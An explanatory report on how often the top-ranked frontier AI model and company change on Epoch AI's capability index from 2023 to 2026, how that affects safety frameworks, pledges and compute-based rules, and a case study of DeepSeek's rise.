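# How often frontier AI leadership changes hands and what that does to safety plans

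## What counts as leading, and why safety plans depend on who leads

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini, and people use them to write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few developers can afford to build such models, and the order among those few changes often. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). First place on the index passed to a new model 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder.

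Governments and companies have drawn up plans to limit the dangers of these models, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control. These plans usually assume something about who the developers are. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that Keir Starmer's government in Britain committed to regulating "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which presumes that those companies are few and easy to identify. A promise or a law written with one set of companies in mind may bind all, some or none of the developers who lead two years later.

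### Frontier models and the ways to reach the frontier

Definitions of the frontier differ mainly in where they set its lower limit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a statement from a non-profit that AI companies fund, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Both limits rise as the field advances, so an unchanged model can fall below them.

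Laws more often set a fixed threshold for the amount of computation used in training, as the think tank Third Way notes. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and the European Union sets it at 10^25. Brundage and colleagues concede that such proxies are imperfect but find them easier to administer, and more predictable for companies, than a ranking by capability.

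**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer's chips perform to train a model. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. More compute tends to produce a better model, but OpenAI's GPT-5 has a higher ECI score than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 less than a seventh of that, though it labels these estimates speculative.

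An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Once people have copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

**Distillation** means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also use distillation to gain capabilities in less time and for less money than developing them alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It says that when Anthropic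 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is one company's account of its rivals, and Anthropic uses it to argue for chip export controls it already favoured. If the account is right, developers behind the leader can use each new leading model to train their own.

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Under most frameworks, the developer adds specified security or safety measures if a model reaches a given capability threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all work this way (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies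 that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's duties depend on what its rivals do.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is a poor long-run measure because it no longer separates the leading models once they all score near 100%. Two models have also often been tested on different benchmarks. The ECI avoids both problems by using item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks.

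Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. Each model has a capability C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, on the same scale, and a slope α. The formula that ties them together is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore much better at distinguishing two models near 145, but WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

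Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of known results. The calculation ignores a model's maker, release date and training compute. A model enters the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes carry little information. The fit is Bayesian, so it yields a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean of that range as the score, along with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scales every other score to match.

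The intervals are wide next to the steps between successive leaders, as four record-setting models in Epoch AI's data show:

| Model | Company | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

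The jump from o1-mini to o1 is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The next two steps, which moved first place to Google DeepMind and then back to OpenAI, are less certain because the neighbouring uncertainty intervals overlap. Scores also shift slightly whenever new results come in, because Epoch AI refits the whole index. A lead of one or two points is best treated as probable.

There is decent evidence that the scale measures something real. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, compared an earlier version of the scores with a separate measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The scores tracked the logarithm of that length closely, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Google DeepMind, whose models are scored on the index, funded the paper and employs two of its five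 authors. Epoch AI holds full rights over the index and publishes the code.

### Gaps in the index

Unreleased models are the largest gap in Epoch AI's data. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI reports only on models its staff can access, and it has no data on models that a company uses purely in-house. Its published table lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. First place on the index therefore means first among models that outsiders can test, and a lead change is dated by a model's release, which may come months after the company had the capability. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI. When the independent evaluator METR examined the company's progress in the autumn of 2026, it arrived at a higher figure than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models, Globaia reports. The omission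 matters for safety because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer.

A single capability score also leaves out differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company can therefore lead in one dangerous skill without leading overall. The size of the lead also varies by skill. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a longer gap than the four-month average for general capability.

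Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks or report only flattering results. Epoch AI counters selective reporting with its own tests and with independent leaderboards. Tuning is harder to correct for, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more. If so, benchmark scores understate how far behind those models are.

### Four kinds of turnover

News reports of a "new leader in AI" run together several events that have little in common for anyone trying to regulate the field.

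Sometimes a company's model is overtaken by another of its own, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini at the top in December 2024. In that case, only the leading model changes. The same managers remain responsible for the leading model, under the same safety framework and legal duties.

*First place passes between established companies.* In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. ProPakistani reported that this was Anthropic's first time at the top since 2024. Different rules may now apply to the most capable model, but regulators already know both firms.

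*A newcomer joins the frontier group.* A developer belongs to this group if its best released model has a lag of seven months or less, where lag is the number of months between the leading model reaching a score and the follower matching it. The group can grow without a change of leader. On a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 kept the first place it had held since 9 June 2026 while the number of frontier labs, by the firm's count, rose from two to six in July. The leader's margin shrank from four points to one.

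*A developer drops out or another company absorbs it.* A developer can drop out without announcing it. If rivals keep advancing, even the leading company leaves the group seven months after its last record unless it releases something better. When a buyer absorbs a developer, the staff and models may carry on under a new owner that never signed the old commitments.

The choice of a seven-month cut-off affects the count of entries and exits. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Because the average lag equals the cut-off, a single release can move a Chinese developer across it. The one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues use would count more developers as leading and produce fewer entries and exits.

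### What each kind of safety plan assumes

Voluntary commitments, which include safety frameworks, are promises that companies make on their own or jointly, often at a government's invitation. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. Because a promise binds only the company that made it, a safety plan that relies on these commitments assumes that the companies that signed will be building the most capable models when the promises have to be kept, or that newcomers will sign as they arrive.

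Under an agreement to slow down, developers or governments would jointly delay training or releasing more capable models. This plan depends on developers outside the agreement being too far behind to take the lead during the delay. If the nearest outsider is four months behind and keeps up its pace, it would catch up four months into a six-month halt and lead for the remaining two. The calculation is less simple if the outsider depends on distillation, because a halt among the leaders also deprives it of stronger models to copy.

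Compute-based oversight attaches duties or monitoring to large training runs, or to the chips and data centres that make them possible. The rules don't have to name companies, because they cover a newcomer as soon as it uses enough compute. This approach depends on frontier training staying expensive and visible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states this premise explicitly, saying that for now and in the coming years only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each only once or twice a year. The approach also depends on capability continuing to track the compute that the rules count. Brundage and colleagues warn that rules which count only a model's initial training now capture less of what makes it capable, because later training by reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering both matter more than they did.

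### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the current frontier group that a pledge, policy or law binds. If the group has six members and four have signed a pledge, coverage is 67%. It doesn't change if one signatory overtakes another. If two newcomers join the group without signing, coverage falls to four out of eight, or 50%, although nobody has broken the pledge. If a signatory then drops out of the group, coverage falls to three out of seven, or 43%.

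Each developer counts equally in this figure, so readers also need to know whether the plan binds the company in first place. A pledge with 67% coverage can stop covering the leader as soon as a non-signatory releases a better model, even though the percentage stays the same. Coverage also does not measure how strict the duties are or whether the signatories carry them out.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, so its coverage of the frontier group depends on which developers sign it. Signatories accept independent outside evaluation of their models, provided they can find qualified assessors. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. As long as Chinese companies don't sign, each one that enters the frontier group lowers the code's coverage.

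## The record of who led, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it stayed first on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's July 2026 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The models that led after GPT-4 stayed first for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's report on the same analysis.

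Those figures count models, but pledges and safety frameworks bind companies. The scores and dates Epoch AI published in September 2026 are enough to count both models and companies. Each row below lists a model that scored higher than every earlier release. "Gain" is its margin over the previous leader.

| Took first place | Model | Company | ECI | Gain | Days first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | – | 352 |
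| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 0.32 | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 1.10 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 1.19 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.20 | 84 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 6.64 | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 6.03 | 104 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.63 | 1.96 | 16 |
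| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 2.43 | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 0.45 | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.49 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 0.29 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.06 | 2.77 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 1.15 | 28 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 2.33 | 49 |
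| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 3.16 | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 0.77 | 85 |

The table's 17 rows after GPT-4 match the 17 changes of leader in the July analysis. The 16 stays in the lead from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro lasted a median of 48 days, which rounds to the seven-week figure.

Nine of the 17 changes moved first place to another company. In the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another. Four of the nine came in 2024, four in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026, all among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. From GPT-4's release to 9 June 2026, OpenAI led on 1,020 of 1,183 days (86%), Anthropic on 124 (10%) and Google on 39 (3%).

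The changes are also unevenly spread over time. OpenAI took first place in September 2024 and held it until June 2026, except for two periods of 16 and 23 days when Google led. A regulator who dealt only with OpenAI during those 21 months would have been dealing with the developer of the top-ranked model on 94% of days.

Individual models lose first place quickly because their leads are small. The median gain in the table is just under two points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the rest of the field makes up two points in about seven weeks. Before then, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by six points a year, and GPT-4 started about three points above that trend.

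### From Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic held first place through the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 in July, about a point and a half short of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September, according to a Chinese news report on the launch of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164, so Fable 5.1 led for a single day. It remained the best model available to the public for slightly longer, because OpenAI at first limited access to Astra to selected organisations, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

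Astra stayed first for 67 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a score of 174, against a revised 169 for Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month. Within about a week, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, says the two models top the index. Hong also tried both on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

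By 9 November, the lead had changed model 20 times and company 11 times since GPT-4, or 21 and 12 times if GPT-6.2 Astra is really ahead. OpenAI had led on 1,087 of the 1,336 days (81%), Anthropic on 210 (16%) and Google on 39. No other company had led. The pattern after 9 June differed from that of the previous two years, with Anthropic leading on 86 of the 153 days and OpenAI on the other 67.

### How firm the changes are

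Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points. Their 90% intervals almost coincide, at 159.33 to 165.76 for Fable 5 and 158.95 to 164.88 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the probability that Fable 5 was the more capable model is about 61%. The errors aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI estimates all scores together, but the change in leader was still only slightly more likely than not to be real.

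Most of the table has the same weakness, since only two of the 17 new leaders, o1-mini and o1, have an interval entirely above that of the model they replaced. Both gained more than six points, but only o1-mini's arrival changed which company was in first place. A change can still be real when the intervals overlap, and the order becomes secure over several changes. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro's interval is entirely above that of Gemini 3 Pro, which had led five months earlier. The index can't show the exact day on which first place changed.

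Refitting the scores can even reverse the order of two models. An earlier set of scores from Epoch AI has Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and GPT-5.2 at 152.03, with no separate score for GPT-5.2 Pro. By those scores, Google would have kept first place on 11 December 2025. In the September 2026 table, even the standard GPT-5.2 is ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, by a quarter of a point.

The claim that only three companies have ever led also depends on a small margin. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, scores 146.91 in the September table, 0.60 below o3-pro and 0.15 below o3. In the Epoch AI scores from the earlier fit, Grok 4 scored 147.42, above o3's 146.76. A small revision could therefore make xAI the leader for up to 29 days, until GPT-5 was released.

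The record of who led also depends on how models are dated. The table credits Google with 16 days in the spring of 2025, between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. But Epoch AI lists o3's publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI had announced the model without releasing it. If leads were counted from publication dates, Google's spring lead would disappear and the number of company-level changes to June 2026 would drop from nine to seven. Similarly, in April 2026, Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release, according to Epoch AI. The September table has no score for that model, so OpenAI keeps the lead for those weeks.

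Excluding OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computing for each answer and cost more, lowers the number of model-level changes from 17 to 15. The nine company-level changes and their dates stay the same.

None of these doubts changes the finding that OpenAI led for most of the period up to June 2026. Even if Google had kept first place until GPT-5.3 Codex arrived in February 2026, and xAI had led for its 29 days, OpenAI would still have led on 935 of the 1,183 days, or 79%. But the short spells in first place, and the number of companies that have had one, depend on differences of a fraction of a point.

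### What other leaderboards show

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, runs an Intelligence Index that also combines many benchmarks. In September 2026 it disagreed with Epoch AI about who was first, and then partly with itself. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent model, but the results that OpenAI published alongside that claim placed it fourth on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index:

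| Model | Company | Intelligence Index v4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 58.7 |

Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53 points. Scores were lower than before because the index had changed its mix of tests and how it scored them. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been 0.3 points in OpenAI's table, was now six points. Neither model had changed much in a week, so the changes to the index must account for nearly all of the increase.

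On LMArena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Fable 5.1 was first on its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), though its error bars overlapped Astra's, according to Improvado, a software vendor that compared the two models for its customers. In early September, then, OpenAI led Epoch AI's index, Anthropic led LMArena's agent leaderboard, and the two companies shared the lead in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

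Part of the disagreement comes from real differences in skill. Lee breaks Epoch AI's scores down by subject. Astra has a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. An index with more coding tests would have favoured Anthropic. The same split appeared in the next generation of models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

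These leaderboards differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic ranks higher, but none ranks a third company first. The difference hardly matters for a safety plan that binds both companies, but it matters a great deal for a rule that applies only to "the leading developer", because someone would have to choose which leaderboard to use.

### How far behind the followers are

A model's lag is the time between the frontier passing its score and its own release. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was released on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.33. GPT-5.3 Codex, the leader in February, had scored 156.22, and the next leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.55 on 5 March. Kimi K3 therefore lagged the frontier by 133 days, or 4.4 months.

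Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval of 154.74 to 159.70, which makes its lag uncertain too. The frontier passed the low end of that range on 11 December 2025, which would make the lag 7.1 months, and the high end on 23 April 2026, which would make it 2.8 months. This calculation holds the leaders' scores fixed, so the full uncertainty is wider.

The same method gives these lags on release day for other developers:

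| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 124.59 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 23 Jul 2024 | 128.97 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.72 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 Jul 2025 | 146.91 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.11 | 6.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 Apr 2026 | 152.56 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 28 Apr 2026 | 142.51 | 16.3 |
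| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 19 May 2026 | 153.55 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.33 | 4.4 |

DeepSeek-R1's lag of 1.1 months looks inconsistent with the four-month minimum that Epoch AI gives for Chinese models since 2023. The discrepancy probably arises because the leading score rises in steps, so the lag depends on which leader it is counted from. R1's score falls between those of o1-mini, from September 2024, and o1, from December. Its lag is 1.1 months counted from o1, the first leader to score higher, and 4.3 months counted from o1-mini, the last leader it outscored. For Kimi K3, the two methods give 4.4 and 5.3 months, and Epoch AI's smooth trend line, which reaches K3's score of 157.33 around 10 February 2026, gives 5.1. Lags from different publications are comparable only if they are counted by the same rule.

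A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a month for every month in which it releases nothing better. Averages over a whole period, such as Epoch AI's seven months for Chinese models, are therefore higher than lags measured on release day. The maximum of 14 months is consistent with the long period when Chinese developers were still working towards GPT-4's level. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the average lag for open-weight models is only four months, largely because it starts in January 2026 and leaves out that earlier period. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States.

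### The frontier group in August of each year

To belong to the frontier group, with its seven-month limit, a developer's best model must in practice beat whatever score was leading seven months earlier. For 15 August 2024 the score to beat is GPT-4's 126.19, for 2025 it is o1's 142.67, and for 2026 it is GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07. A shorter window raises the bar and a longer one lowers it, so each column adds to the one on its left:

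| 15 August | Within four months | Added at seven months | Added at twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Google, Mistral | none |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Alibaba | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral, Meta, Microsoft |
| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta | Z.ai, Thinking Machines |

With the seven-month window, the group had five members in 2024, five in 2025 and eight in 2026. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta and Mistral dropped out, and xAI and Alibaba joined. Between 2025 and 2026, no company left, Moonshot and DeepSeek joined, and Meta returned. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the group in all three years.

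The 2026 count of eight companies is uncertain. DeepSeek's best model scored 155.18 and Meta's 155.16, about a tenth of a point above the threshold, and each score has an uncertainty interval of roughly four points. A six-month window would exclude DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, leaving five companies. An eight-month window would include the same eight. A four-month window would give a much smaller group, and in 2025 it would have excluded Anthropic, which led the index both before and after.

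The choice of day matters as much as the choice of window. On 10 July 2026 the group had six members: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba. Two days later only OpenAI and Anthropic remained, because GPT-5.2 Pro's jump to 155.07 had just become more than seven months old and the best models from the other four were below that level. Moonshot joined with Kimi K3 on 16 July. Alibaba returned on 2 August, Meta on 5 August and xAI on 12 August. Google returned and DeepSeek joined on 13 August, bringing the group to eight two days before the date used in the table.

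Google, one of three companies ever to hold first place, was outside the frontier group for a month because it had gone a few months without a strong enough release, not because its work had declined. Short absences like this are weak evidence of whether a developer can build dangerous models. Mistral's exit is better established, since its best model in April 2026 only matched the level of December 2024.

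The share of the group that a pledge covers also changes sharply between dates. A pledge signed only by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have covered 60% of the group in August 2024 and August 2025, 100% in mid-July 2026, when the group had only two members and both had signed, and 38% in August 2026. Anyone judging a plan by its coverage should check several dates, or use a window long enough to span the gaps between a company's releases.

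### Forecasts of who would lead

Early in 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch published *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, which ranks five American companies on the quality of their models, data, computing power, talent and use of AI in their own research. Google had the best average rank at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. FutureSearch nevertheless predicted that Anthropic would be first at the end of the year, because it gave more weight to talent and AI-assisted research. It put Google and OpenAI in a possible tie for second.

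With weeks of 2026 left, the pick of Anthropic looks right or half right, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level. It did better than always naming OpenAI, which would have been correct at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 but would at best be tied now. Overruling the average was also sound, because Google has not led on any day of 2026.

Two details weaken the forecast as evidence of foresight. FutureSearch already thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the best model when it made the prediction, so it was partly predicting that what it saw as the current leader would stay ahead, although Epoch AI's index put Opus 4.5 five points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. The forecast also considered too narrow a set of companies. None of the five was Chinese, but by mid-August Moonshot had a higher score than Google, and Alibaba had a higher score than xAI and Meta.

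The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. Its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* requires that first place reflect broad capability, not just one narrow task, and survive routine updates. On the evidence so far, the prediction has missed. When the State of AI Report last updated its assessment, Chinese models had reached LMArena's top five but none had taken first place. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Artificial Analysis's index.

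How close Chinese models came to the lead depends on the measure. State of AI Report puts the remaining distance at roughly one release cycle and cites a Stanford review that describes the gap between American and Chinese models as effectively closed. The report's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which narrowly beat o1 on several benchmarks, including a mathematics competition (79.8% to 79.2%). But on Epoch AI's broader index, R1 was three points behind o1. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was five points behind the leader, and first place had changed hands twice since the top score passed K3's.

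A Chinese developer could still take first place with an unusually large jump. OpenAI gained six points with o1-mini and another six with o1. A gain of that size over Kimi K3 would have put Moonshot narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5 that July. But OpenAI made both jumps as it introduced reasoning models, and no new leader from then until June 2026 gained more than 3.2 points.

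## DeepSeek: a newcomer from a hedge fund

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer that grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. DeepSeek's first model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in November 2023, was 31 points behind GPT-4. Less than 15 months later, its R1 model was three points behind the leader.

### The fund and its chips

Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer in the mid-2010s to trade Chinese shares with machine learning. That work needs graphics processors, the chips that also train language models, and the fund bought far more of them than most trading firms own. A paper by its engineers describes Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. High-Flyer began building it in 2021, before the United States restricted sales of the A100 to China in October 2022. The fund's engineers also learned from running the cluster how to train models on thousands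 of chips at once.

In 2023 High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company to pursue general AI. Calcalist reports that Liang controls it alongside the fund, and that it has close ties to government-linked hardware platforms and to Zhejiang Lab, a state-affiliated research institute. High-Flyer paid for the early research, so DeepSeek held no funding rounds that might have alerted outsiders. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, citing foreign press reports, says DeepSeek has since raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) from investors, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL leading its second round.

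### Rise, decline and partial recovery

The table compares DeepSeek's main models with the leader on the day each came out, using scores from Epoch AI and the same lag calculation as before.

| Model | Release | ECI | Leader that day | Gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.59 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.61 | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 133.12 | o1, 142.67 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
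| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.72 | o1, 142.67 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| R1 (May update) | 28 May 2025 | 141.97 | o3, 147.06 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | 144.99 | GPT-5, 150.00 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.47 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.06 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| V4-Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 149.24 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.71 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| V4 Pro 0813 | 13 Aug 2026 | 155.18 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

V2 and R1 had the same gap but very different lags, because the top score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4 and was rising much faster by the time of R1.

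DeepSeek's models kept improving after R1, but the frontier improved faster. Between December 2025 and April 2026, DeepSeek's score rose by 2.8 points and the leading score by 8.7. The April gap was wider because GPT-5.5 Pro had come out the day before V4-Pro. Against the previous leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, the gap would have been 9.3 points. By mid-August, DeepSeek had gained another 5.9 points, while the leading score had risen by less than one.

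A separate measurement supports the April figure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some private. V4-Pro scored 97% on mathematics competition problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it scored 44% against 78% on a private software engineering test and 32% against 71% on hard cybersecurity exercises.

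DeepSeek had already joined and left the frontier group twice before 2026, the first year it appears in the previous section's August snapshots. It first qualified with V3 in December 2024 and dropped out on 17 July 2025, when o1's score became seven months old. V3.2-Exp brought it back from 29 September to 16 November 2025. V3.2 then missed the threshold by 0.6 points, and DeepSeek stayed out until 13 August 2026. A regulator that listed frontier developers once a year, in August, would have missed R1.

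DeepSeek has since released V4.1-Flash, which has no score in the September data. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports the company's claim that this model beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 on several benchmarks. If it matches Kimi K3 overall, it would score about 157, but CAISI's experience with V4-Pro is a reason to wait for outside tests.

### What let DeepSeek catch up

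The A100 cluster let DeepSeek's researchers run many experiments before they committed to a large model. For V3 they used the H800, a version of Nvidia's next chip that complied with the 2022 export rules until Washington tightened them in October 2023. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, says DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of chips "that are currently restricted from export". That wording also covers chips that DeepSeek or High-Flyer bought while the sales were legal, so it does not establish a breach of the rules.

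DeepSeek's first language models largely followed the design of Llama, which Meta had published along with the weights. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It did not publish how it trained o1, but competitors could see from the release that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, ten weeks later, on 20 November, and R1 itself two months after that (DeepSeek, 2025). In Epoch AI's list of early reasoning models, R1 is the first from a company other than OpenAI.

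DeepSeek's V2 and V3 reduce computation with a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into many small parts and uses only a few for each token (a word or word fragment). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Both models also compress their record of earlier text, so long answers take less memory to produce.

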